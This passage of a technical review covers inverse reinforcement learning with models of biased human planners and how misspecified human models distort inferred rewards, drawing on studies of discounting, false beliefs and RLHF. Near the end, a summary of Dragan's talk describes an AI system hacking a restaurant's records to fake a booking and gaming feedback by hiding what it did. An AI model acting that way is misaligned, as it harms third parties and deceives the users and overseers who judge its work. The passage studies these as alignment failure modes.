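Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, distinguish two kinds of planner who discount in this way. A *naive* planner assumes that their later self will weigh things up as they do now, so a naive walker takes the usual street and gives in. A *sophisticated* planner foresees giving in, and may take a longer street to avoid the shop. Both choose an action with probability proportional to exp(β EU), where

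EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ].

U is the undiscounted reward, and a′ is the action the person expects to take next. The naive planner predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1. The sophisticated planner uses a delay of 0, which is the delay that will apply when the person takes a′. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds a *resolute* planner, who sticks to the plan they made at the start, and proves that all three are optimal planners if discounting is exponential.

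Evans and colleagues also allowed for false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed shop is open. Their algorithm starts with uniform priors over the person's rewards, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type of planner, and infers all of them together.

In their main example, someone in a small grid town goes out for lunch three times. They eat at a doughnut shop twice. The other time, they take a long route that avoids the doughnut shop and eat at a vegetarian café. Under a model without hyperbolic discounting, the inference is that they prefer doughnuts and that the trip to the café was noise. The full model gives a probability of 59% that they prefer the café. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three lunches to 50 people, 54% said the person preferred the café.

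The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. With 50 participants, 54% is compatible with an even split, and the share of people who choose an answer isn't the same as one observer's confidence in it.

Two other experiments asked people to explain a single choice of where to eat lunch. The 120 participants in the first had already seen the person choose the café twice, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The 71 participants in the second hadn't seen any earlier choices and didn't know whether the person had accurate beliefs. They wrote their own explanations, and mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation. One suggested that the person had been heading for a noodle shop and found it closed. How people explain a choice evidently depends a lot on what else they know. All three experiments test whether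 the algorithm interprets behaviour as people do, which is only useful if people interpret it correctly. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard for judging the algorithm as a priority.

### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

Someone may know where everything is and still be wrong about the effects of their own actions. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, model a person who plans well in an imagined world that differs from the real one:

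Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], summing over next states s′.

T̂ describes how the person believes actions change the state. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the true transitions instead and solves for the reward R. Reddy and colleagues first gave people tasks with known rewards and solved for T̂, which one can then use to infer the reward in a new task. A single training task isn't enough to identify T̂, because a belief that every action leads straight to the target would explain any behaviour.

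Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, which could be in any of nine places. Players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the physics that best explained their actions ran more slowly than the real game. Reddy and colleagues then built an assistant that estimated where the player expected each action to lead and took whichever action would really lead there. Players' success rate rose significantly with its help. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

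The inferred physics was useful, but players may not have believed in it. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped players whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that people may instead know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much computation. The two explanations call for different help, since a lesson on gravity would help a misinformed player but might do nothing for one who couldn't calculate quickly enough.

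### Choosing between routines

Someone crossing a city may compare walking with taking a taxi and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, even if that would be fastest. An observer who assumes they considered every option may conclude that they enjoy riding in taxis. Cundy and Filan (2018) use this example in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to argue that people choose largely between ready-made routines.

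They call a routine an *option*. The person picks option o with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, o)) and follows it until it ends. Single actions count as very short options. The observer sees only the actions, so the likelihood has to cover every way of dividing them into options:

P(actions | R) = Σ P(actions | options) P(options | R), summing over sequences of options.

The number of sequences can grow exponentially, which is the method's main practical weakness.

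In a simulation, a taxi driver knew good routes to places near the town's landmarks but not always to the landmarks themselves. From five trips, the method assigned the driver's true reward function a probability of 0.55, even though it had to infer which routines the driver used. Ordinary Bayesian IRL assigned the true reward function a probability of less than 0.03. In a related test, this probability fell as ordinary Bayesian IRL was given more trips.

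For human data, Cundy and Filan used Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The game assigns the target, so the right answer is known. Given a player's first few clicks, the model had to distinguish the target from another article equally far away, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Adding routines for reaching familiar articles, such as those on Europe or the United States, raised accuracy from 62% to 66%. The best fit used about 150 routines. The gain was modest, and earlier researchers had done better with hand-designed features based on the articles' text.

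### Plans that stop early

People usually start acting before they have finished planning. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model someone who searches for a plan for a while, carries out the most promising part of one, and then searches again. The number of states the planner examines before stopping is random. At each point, the search continues from state s with probability proportional to

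exp(−f(s)/ν),

where f(s) is the cost of reaching s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance, and ν sets how erratic the search is.

A planner of this kind can permanently fail to reach its goal. In one maze, an agent that wants a blue gem uses up its first key on a door that brings it closer, before collecting the two more keys it needs. It can no longer get the gem, but the algorithm still correctly infers that the gem was its goal. A Boltzmann-rational model handles such cases badly because all its randomness is in the actions. It treats a step backwards as a likely slip, so in another maze it continued to favour a yellow gem after the agent had turned back for a different key.

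In a pilot study by Tan and colleagues, eight people watched ten journeys, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged the agent's goal along the way. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the search model's and at 0.51 with the Boltzmann-rational model's. The team also tested their algorithm on journeys by five people. Three quarters of the way through a journey, the goal it rated most likely was correct 79% of the time with three possible goals and 73% of the time with five.

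Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, make the amount of planning something to infer. They object that a Boltzmann-rational person finds a well-hidden good move as easily as an obvious one, because only a move's value affects how likely it is. In their model, the person has a thinking budget b that the observer can't see:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) π(a | s; R, b), summing over budgets b.

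The last term is the choice that a particular search algorithm would make after b steps. Many search algorithms improve their answer gradually, so a single long run also gives the answer for every smaller b.

In simulated mazes, where the agents did plan this way, the method predicted 44% of actions, against 20% for a Boltzmann-rational model. With human data, there was almost no gain. In chess, the method predicted about 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.6–43.8% for a method that inferred how closely players stuck to typical human moves. In a game where one player describes a colour for another to pick out, it did about as well as a Boltzmann-rational model. Still, the chess budgets seemed sensible, since they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available.

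More recent work lets planning depth vary from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, trained several planners that share one reward function. Each adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for later rewards. A separate network sets the weight of each planner in each situation. In data from 52 people crossing a simulated road, the method predicted 64.7% of actions correctly, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Both tests used scenarios left out of training. Measures based on the inferred depth also correlated with how anxious or impulsive people said they were.

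These are large gains in prediction, but Kim and colleagues report that the reward they inferred was consistent with the one the standard method had found. On these two tasks, the better model of planning seems to have changed the account of how people think much more than the account of what they want.

### What the walker's evenings imply under each model

Suppose again that β = 1 and the walker buys cake on 70% of evenings. For simplicity, we fix the regret at −10 and drop the exponential discount. As before, a 70% purchase rate means that buying seems about 0.85 better than walking on at the moment of choice.

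Let x be the pleasure of the cake. A walker who foresees everything, including the regret of 10, compares x − 10 with 0, so x must be 10.85, and each slice leaves them better off by 0.85. A walker who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 halves the regret and compares x − 5 with 0, so x must be 5.85. Each slice then leaves them worse off by 4.15 when pleasure and regret both count in full. The other models give different answers.

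| How the walker chooses | Pleasure of cake | Pleasure minus regret |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees everything, with some noise | 10.85 | +0.85 |
| Thinks ahead on half of evenings and ignores the regret on the rest | 9.6 | −0.4 |
| Picks a routine that joins cake to a stroll in the park worth 3 | 7.85 | −2.15 |
| Discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1 | 5.85 | −4.15 |
| Thinks regret has a 50% chance when it is certain | 5.85 | −4.15 |
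| Never looks beyond the purchase | 0.85 | −9.15 |

All six fit the purchase rate exactly, but only the first would lead a machine to buy the walker cake.

Some of these models can be told apart by their predictions in new situations. If somebody convinces the walker that regret is certain, a walker who had underestimated it should go from buying cake on 70% of evenings to under 2%, while one who knew all along but was tempted should not change. If the shop instead sells only to people who order from the office, three steps ahead, the tempted walker should order on about 37% of days and the misinformed one should continue at 70%. Both would be better off without cake, but the misinformed walker needs information, while the tempted one needs an earlier deadline for ordering.

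Such experiments can only compare models that somebody has written down. They also can't rule out the reversed version of the winning model, because it predicts the same behaviour.

### Fixing the goal and measuring the bias

If the observer already knows the goal, behaviour can reveal the biases instead. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, call one version of this *inverse bounded rational control*. Their agent maximises

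expected utility − λ₁D − λ₂M − λ₃S.

D, M and S are KL divergences. D measures how far the agent's choices depart from a default policy, M how far its model of the world departs from an unbiased one, and S how much new evidence shifts its beliefs relative to what it expected. The investigator specifies the utility and infers the multipliers, which represent how flexible, optimistic and adaptable the agent is.

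One simulation modelled doctors deciding when to stop testing a patient. The reward was −1 for each test, 10 for a correct diagnosis and −36 for a wrong one. One doctor treated each test result as stronger evidence than it was. Another interpreted the results correctly but made a diagnosis on too little evidence. Both tended to diagnose the disease after two positive tests, when an unbiased doctor would have waited for a third.

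The method told the two doctors apart. Ordinary IRL had only the reward to adjust, so it concluded that both worried less about wrong diagnoses than they really did. It put the ratio between the values of wrong and correct diagnoses at −2.7 for one doctor and −2.6 for the other, when the true ratio was −3.6. (The general theorems about such distortions are a separate subject.)

Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease in which clinicians decided whether to order brain scans. Clinicians appeared less optimistic about patients over 75, women, and people with a genetic risk factor. But this result depends on the utility function the investigators chose, which subtracted 1 for a scan and added 2.5 for reaching 90% certainty about the patient's condition. If clinicians valued certainty more highly, the same scans would imply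 different biases. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their parameters as an "as-if" interpretation, not a theory of what goes on in a clinician's head. Stating the goal in advance may be reasonable for a hospital, but the walker's goal is still in dispute.

### Errors as a good use of limited thought

A list of separate biases has no obvious end. *Resource rationality* is an attempt to explain many of them at once by assuming that people make the best use they can of limited time, attention and memory. On this view, someone who forgets to compare electricity tariffs may be acting sensibly, since the comparison would take an afternoon and save very little money.

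Even Boltzmann-rational choice fits this description, as Cundy and Filan note, citing work by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun. Suppose a person starts with a default policy π₀ and pays for the thinking needed to move away from it. They maximise

Σ π(a)Q(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀), summing over actions a.

The best policy is then

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(βQ(a)).

If the default gives every action equal probability, this is the usual Boltzmann formula. The noise then reflects the effort of thinking, and a higher β means that thinking takes less effort.

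The inferred value depends on the default, though. With an even default and β = 1, buying cake on 70% of evenings means that cake is worth 0.85. If the walker's habit is instead to buy on 90% of evenings unless they stop to think, the odds of buying have fallen from 9:1 to 7:3, so cake must be worth ln(2.33/9), or about −1.35. An observer who sees only the purchases can't tell which default is right.

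Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, apply the idea to attention. A driver overtaking a car should notice another vehicle in the passing lane but can ignore one parked at the roadside. Their model driver picks a set of objects C to think about, with probability proportional to

exp( V(C) − |C| + H(C) ).

V(C) is how well the driver would really do if they planned with only those objects in mind, and |C|, the number of objects, represents mental effort. These two terms are the resource-rational part. H(C) covers leftover habits, such as a tendency to ignore ice that someone might acquire by driving mostly in southern California.

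They simulated a driver with this habit and gave an IRL method 100 of the driver's journeys. The method was given the true reward and could add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the noise and discount rate. The best-fitting policy was more erratic than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the destination. It also largely avoided one of two ice patches that the driver had crossed about equally often. A reward function that could assign any value to each action after each possible history could have reproduced the behaviour, as the greedy pair does, but it would not have shown that the driver wasn't looking.

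Banerjee and colleagues could often recover such habits from behaviour, though less well when ignoring an object was very dangerous. A tendency to overlook parked cars was hard to detect because the penalty for hitting one made most drivers attend to them anyway. In ten traffic scenes taken from real roads, about 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate three habits. All the drivers in these tests were simulated, and the observer always knew the reward. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and habits together to future work.

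Resource rationality helps narrow the range of plausible planners when the effort of thinking can be measured independently, for instance by timing people or tracking their eyes. Without such measurements, it constrains very little. If considering anything except cake takes enough effort, buying cake every evening is a good use of limited thought whatever the walker wants, so the explanation becomes another version of the indifferent pair.

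It also doesn't settle which errors a machine should correct. Suppose cake leaves the walker worse off by 0.4, but thinking it through at the window takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1. The best the walker can do is then to buy the cake without thinking. A machine that can do the thinking without any effort from the walker could steer them home by another street, leaving them 0.4 better off each evening. The walker might be grateful, or might feel that part of what they wanted was an evening walk without anyone weighing up the cake.

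## How far a wrong model of the human distorts the inferred goals

Nobody has an exact model of how the cake-shop walker makes decisions, and probably nobody ever will. A nearly right model might be enough if it led to a nearly right reward function, because the inferred goals would then become more accurate as psychology improved. But if a tiny mistake about how the walker plans can make us infer that someone who likes cake wants to avoid it, better psychology may not help much.

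### Good predictions from a wrong explanation

A reward function is a *latent variable*, something a model includes but nobody observes. Training improves the model's predictions of actions, which can be observed. Steinhardt and Evans argue in an AI Alignment Forum post that a misspecified model, one that doesn't match how the person produces behaviour, can therefore predict actions well and still be badly wrong about values.

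An observer can infer the wrong goals by misjudging what the person is able to do. Suppose the observer thinks the cake shop sells fruit when it doesn't. The walker never buys any, so the observer concludes that they dislike fruit, and correctly predicts every evening that they won't buy it. Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. An algorithm has to determine whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values, but the video doesn't show the mental process that would settle the question.

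An algorithm that infers goals can also be wrong about what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, an algorithm that assumes they remember them may infer that they like resetting them.

Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. The work has a disutility of 1, and the algorithm infers how much she values finishing. One version assumes she is optimal apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigns a very high probability to her valuing finishing less than she dislikes the work. When she finally does the task, its estimate returns to roughly where it started, because it now attributes the whole sequence to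 noise. A version that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

Long-term plans cause a different problem, because a model with the wrong goal can predict behaviour better than one with the right goal. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they simply enjoy boring tasks predicts 99% of days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could get every day right, but if it wrongly predicts two days off, it scores 98%. Steinhardt and Evans accept that including the goal may also improve predictions of *how* the person does the task. As a discouraging precedent, they cite models that built in the tree structure of sentences, which predicted the next word less well than models that mostly treated text as a chain of words.

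Most available records cover many people, each for only a short time. A till might show that 70% of passers-by bought cake, but not whether everyone buys it on 70% of evenings or 70% of people buy it every evening. Online services follow individuals for years, but they may record someone reading course notes every night and have no record of the exam.

A model in which people enjoy boring tasks will fail as soon as people can take a short cut to the goal. Other wrong models can keep predicting behaviour correctly. For example, Bob, a long-term smoker, would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations, and Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL algorithms wouldn't find his true values even with unlimited data from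 such situations.

### Two standards for a correct reward

To find out which mistakes matter, one needs a definition of a reward that is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply one. Let g be the person's real planner and f the planner that the algorithm assumes. If the true reward is R\*, the algorithm observes the policy g(R\*). Given unlimited data, it settles on some reward R′ that explains this policy under its own assumption:

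f(R′) = g(R\*).

The assumed planner f is *robust* to g if every R′ the algorithm could infer is equivalent to R\*. Skalse and Abate use two kinds of equivalence. The weaker kind requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stronger kind matters when a machine can't achieve the best policy and has to choose among the others.

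Suppose chocolate cake is worth 10 to the walker, lemon cake 9 and going without 0. The walker picks the best option 50% of the time, the second best 30% and the worst 20%, however far apart their values are. An algorithm that assumes a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 infers the values from the logarithms of these frequencies. With going without set to 0, it gets 0.92 for chocolate and 0.41 for lemon, so it correctly identifies the best option. But suppose a machine uses these values to choose between a shop that certainly has lemon cake and one with an even chance of having chocolate cake or nothing. The first shop is really worth 9 and the second 5, but their inferred values are 0.41 and 0.46, so the machine wrongly picks the second.

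The main theorems say exactly which real planners each standard assumption can tolerate.

| Assumed planner | Tolerated if only the optimal policies must be right | Tolerated if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Nothing | Nothing; it can fail even when the assumption is true |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any planner that makes the best actions the most likely ones in every state and never rules an action out | A wrong β |
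| Maximum causal entropy | Some other planners, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational is safer than assuming they are optimal. The assumption works for a walker who is clumsy, or more easily distracted on some evenings than others, as long as the best action remains the most common one. It fails when temptation makes a worse action the most common, as with the hyperbolic discounter who bought cake on 70% of evenings and lost 4.15 with each purchase.

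### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate found the result about discount factors surprising, because researchers often choose them fairly arbitrarily.

The original walker shows how this can happen. Buying cake brought a pleasure of 10 and then a regret of −10, so with γ = 0.9 it was worth 1. Suppose an algorithm knows that β = 1, and correctly works out from the walker's choices that buying is worth 1, but thinks that γ = 0.95. If x is the reward for buying and y the reward for the evening afterwards, the algorithm will accept any pair for which

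x + 0.95y = 1.

One such pair is x = −94 and y = 100, which describes someone who hates buying cake but loves the evening that follows. With the true discount factor, this reward makes buying worth −94 + 90 = −4. The inferred reward therefore fits the walker's behaviour perfectly but implies the opposite choice.

Wrong transition probabilities allow the same construction. Suppose the chance of a regretful evening is 51% but the algorithm assumes it is 50%. Ignoring discounting, the algorithm can explain the purchases with a reward of 102 for a good evening and −100 for a regretful one. These rewards average 1 at the assumed odds but −1.02 at the true odds.

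Skalse and Abate's first paper suggested that a discount factor close to the truth would presumably give a reward close to the truth. Checking this requires a measure of distance between rewards. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is unsuitable because it doesn't reflect how rewards rank policies. Multiplying a reward R by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing the ranking, while 0.001R and −0.001R are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses the STARC distance, which removes the parts of each reward that can't affect the ranking, such as potential shaping, then scales both rewards to the same size and compares them. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank policies identically and 1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

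By this measure, their earlier guess was too optimistic. No matter how close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, a value they describe as very large. The same is true for the transition probabilities. These results apply to any planner whose policy doesn't depend on the parts of the reward that the measure removes, including all three standard planners.

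The guarantee fails because at least one reward that fits the behaviour is badly wrong, but an algorithm might not choose that reward. In the cake example, the wrong reward has values of around 100 that almost cancel. If the algorithm assumed γ = 0.901, the evening would have to be worth more than 1,000 before the advice reversed. A prior that favours modest rewards would make such explanations very unlikely. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might remove the bad cases, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward. A preference for modest rewards could mislead if a person's strong feelings about something really do almost cancel.

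### Opposite goals behind similar behaviour

In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate also study small errors in the observed policy, whatever causes them. An algorithm can be safe from such errors only if very different rewards always lead to noticeably different behaviour. They prove that this condition fails for every *continuous* planner, meaning one whose policy changes only slightly when the reward does. Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy planners are both continuous.

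Suppose regret is −10 and γ = 0.9 again. If the pleasure of cake is 9.1, buying is worth 0.1, and at β = 1 the walker buys on 52.5% of evenings. If the pleasure is 8.9, buying is worth −0.1 and the walker buys on 47.5%. These two walkers need opposite advice, but an observer would need about 600 evenings, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 on which one they were watching. Any flaw in the model that shifts the predicted frequency by five percentage points could reverse the conclusion, no matter how long the observer watched.

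If β is 1, the mistake does little harm, because bad advice leaves the walker only 0.1 worse off each evening. But the same frequencies could come from a very distracted walker with β = 0.01, for whom the right choice is better by 10. STARC distance doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, so both mistakes count as total reversals. The theorem therefore sounds somewhat worse than it is for an observer who knows β, though an observer who doesn't know it has more reason to worry.

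### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report a more hopeful result in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They study algorithms that choose the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable, and measure the human model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual choices and those the model predicts.

If actions vary continuously, then for any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a person whose choices differ arbitrarily little from the model's predictions but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. In one example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. The person is noisily rational, except that when θ is almost 0, so that low numbers are best, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts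 to pick a number in one tiny interval.

Suppose this interval lies around 0.9 and is a trillionth wide. The person still lands in it less than once in a thousand choices, and the divergence is only about 0.01 nats. But if the single recorded choice falls there, the algorithm infers from the high number that θ is close to 1, even though the quirk makes a θ near 0 a much better explanation. Hong and colleagues had to place the quirk exactly where the data were, and they reasonably think that real people's errors are unlikely to line up with the data in this way.

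Their good news depends on a condition called *strong log-concavity*. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter increases can't become attractive again as it increases further. Under this condition,

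expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL(person‖model),

where the divergence is averaged over the situations the person encounters. If the model's error falls to a tenth, so does the bound.

For the walker's choice at β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of buying. As p rises from 70% to 99%, the curvature falls from 0.21 to about 0.01, and 2/c rises from about 10 to about 200. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for people whose choices are nearly certain. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, and warn that relying on the bound in such a case could lead to catastrophic errors that nobody notices.

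Hong and colleagues also prove that a small error in the discount factor causes at most a proportionally small divergence in the inferred reward. This appears to contradict Skalse and Abate, but the two results differ in what the algorithm is allowed to infer. Suppose it already knows that regret is −10 and has to find only the pleasure of cake. With γ = 0.95 instead of 0.9, it infers a pleasure of 10.5 instead of 10, a small error that does no harm here. Fixing regret at −10 rules out the absurd solution with a regret of −94 and a pleasure of 100. Hong and colleagues assume throughout that a single reward fits best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Skalse and Abate also object that the proof measures error by the ordinary distance between parameters and leaves open how often log-concavity holds.

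The numerical bounds are also very loose. For two actions, rewards of up to 10, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the bound on the divergence is 400 nats, while the actual divergence in the cake example is about 0.03 nats.

The experiments are more informative about typical cases. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer reward, and the algorithm had to infer how much the goal was worth. Some of these people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others were short-sighted. In a version of Lunar Lander, the algorithm had to infer where simulated players were trying to land, although they misjudged how strongly the thrusters pushed or were still learning the game. In all these tests, small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward.

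Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, apparently because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained an imitator on the combined recordings and treated it as the true human. They gave the algorithm a model that mixed near-perfect play with the imitator's. As the imitator's share increased, the error in the inferred landing place fell smoothly.

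This is decent evidence that ordinary biases don't usually ruin the inference. But the algorithm had only one number to infer in each test, and the models of the human improved by moving straight towards the truth. Psychologists are more likely to correct one bias and miss another. Suppose the walker expects regret to be twice as bad as it is, while temptation halves the weight they give it. The two errors cancel, so a model with neither bias infers the right pleasure from the walker's purchases. A model that includes only the temptation underestimates the pleasure by 5.

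That example doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem measures a model's error by how well it predicts the person's behaviour *given their true reward*, and by that measure the model with one real bias is worse than the model with none. But nobody can calculate this error without knowing the true reward.

### Overestimating how careful people are

According to Skalse and Abate's theorems, a wrong β does no harm to an algorithm with unlimited data about a Boltzmann-rational person. But it can do a lot of harm when the algorithm has little data. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, using small grids where the colour of each square determined its reward. The algorithm received only five pieces of feedback, such as demonstrations of a route or comparisons between two routes. Assuming β = 1 worked badly when the simulated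 people were much noisier than β = 1 implies. Estimating β beforehand, from tasks whose rewards were known, worked nearly as well as using the true value.

Overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, their true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever β the algorithm assumes. But suppose they once choose an option worse by 2 than the only alternative. With β = 1, that slip has a probability of 12% under the true reward. With β = 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so the algorithm will accept almost any other reward that makes the slip look deliberate. Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side.

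They also simulated people with systematic biases, to see whether adjusting β could make up for leaving the bias out of the model. Adjusting β helped with short-sighted people and with people who judged an experience by its most intense moment, though often much less than knowing the true bias did. It didn't help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. The β that best fitted these people varied from one reward to another, so an estimate from one task didn't carry over well to the next.

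A demonstration is in effect a choice among all possible routes, and for careful people it revealed more than a comparison between two. For noisy people the comparison revealed more, because it left them fewer ways to give an uninformative answer. In a study with seven users, Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip. Estimating β improved the rewards learned from these demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly. Estimating β helped most when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

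Seven people is a very small sample, and estimating β requires participants to pursue a goal the researchers have set. That is easy on a coloured grid, but the walker would have to pretend to have an assigned attitude to cake, and might be more careful when pretending than at the shop window.

### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

Irrational behaviour can make goals easier to infer if the algorithm models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared rational and irrational people in three simulated environments, giving the algorithm the correct model in each case. Some kinds and degrees of irrationality led to better inferences about the reward than rational behaviour did. They also proved there is no limit to how much more informative irrational behaviour can be.

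Perfectly rational people with different goals often do the same thing. Suppose buying cake takes effort worth −5 and eating it leads to regret worth −100. A rational person never buys it, whether the pleasure of eating it is worth 2 or 9, so an observer can't infer the pleasure from their behaviour. Someone who mistakenly ignores the regret buys the cake if the pleasure is worth 9 but not if it is worth 2, so an observer can tell which it is from their choice.

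Chan and colleagues find this encouraging, since learning how people go wrong is probably easier than making them rational. But the advantage depends on having the right model. An observer who assumed the short-sighted walker was rational would conclude from one purchase that cake was worth more than 105.

### Learning from comparisons

Many AI developers learn rewards from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two outputs and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and train the AI system to earn a high reward from it. They usually assume, again, that the person is Boltzmann-rational, but here the person chooses between two whole outputs.

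This assumption allows for noise but not for consistent mistakes. Suppose an accurate but hesitant answer is worth 1 to a user and a confident wrong one is worth 0, but a confident tone makes any answer seem better by 1.5. At β = 1, the user will choose the wrong answer 62% of the time. The assumption fits these choices perfectly if the reward treats a confident tone as valuable in itself. More comparisons reduce the statistical uncertainty about this reward without correcting it.

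In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes several ways in which people's feedback misrepresents what they want. In one example, a user asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the restaurant's records and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees the booking and gives it a thumbs up. As in the case of the closed café, the algorithm assumes that the person knew something they didn't. In another example, someone with an addiction may prefer the reply that feeds it at the time, although they would rather be free of it. Dragan sums up by saying that "our feedback sucks", even before accounting for the fact that different people want different things.

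One common proposal is to keep the system uncertain about the reward instead of settling on a single estimate. Dragan thinks this helps when the data don't distinguish between explanations, for example when good answers also happened to contain emojis. It doesn't help with a systematic bias. After 1,000 comparisons by the user who is impressed by confidence, a system that started out uncertain would assign a high probability to confidence being valuable.

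Dragan doesn't expect capable systems to be ignorant of what people want. A language model can probably predict that its user would object to the hacked booking. It is harder to get that knowledge into the reward, which developers still infer from the thumbs up. Dragan thinks this mismatch also encourages deception, because a system that knows people would object can earn more reward by hiding what it did.

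### Choosing well when several rewards fit

Most algorithms pick one of the rewards that fit the data and then act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping all of them and choosing the action whose worst possible loss is smallest:

choose x to minimise the maximum of L(r, x), over all rewards r that fit.

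L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. Demonstrations and comparisons each rule out some candidate rewards, so both can narrow the same set. The worst-case loss over the rewards that remain shows whether the feedback is good enough for its purpose.

In one illustration, Alice values a ball, a square and a triangle at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and an algorithm estimates how strongly she prefers one way of driving past such objects to another. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the reward functions that still fit her feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm reports the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary one of these reward functions could have given an error of up to 1.64. The range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback aren't enough to tell which way of driving Alice prefers, but the algorithm's output makes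 this clear.

The same rule gives a sensible answer for the walker if we consider only two candidates, that the walker foresees everything or that they are giving in to temptation. Each slice leaves them better off by 0.85 in the first case and worse off by 4.15 in the second. A machine that always buys cake could therefore lose 4.15 an evening, while one that never buys could lose 0.85. The rule has the machine buy cake on 17% of evenings, which reduces the worst expected loss to 0.71.

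This approach protects against ambiguity but not against a wrong model of the person, because it assumes that the true reward is in the set. If Alice picks the wrong option in a comparison by mistake, the algorithm may permanently discard her true reward. Lazzati and Metelli allow demonstrations to fall short of the best possible result by a stated amount. Someone has to choose that amount, and a larger amount lets in more rewards and makes the worst case worse. If the set contained every reward, no choice could bring the worst loss below half the maximum, as in Everitt and colleagues' theorem.

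### Knowing the goal and still not knowing what happens next

Even someone who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict its behaviour in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI agents under assumptions that make prediction easier: the agent chooses whatever it believes is best, its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in its training environment, and the observer can see the results and knows the agent's goal.

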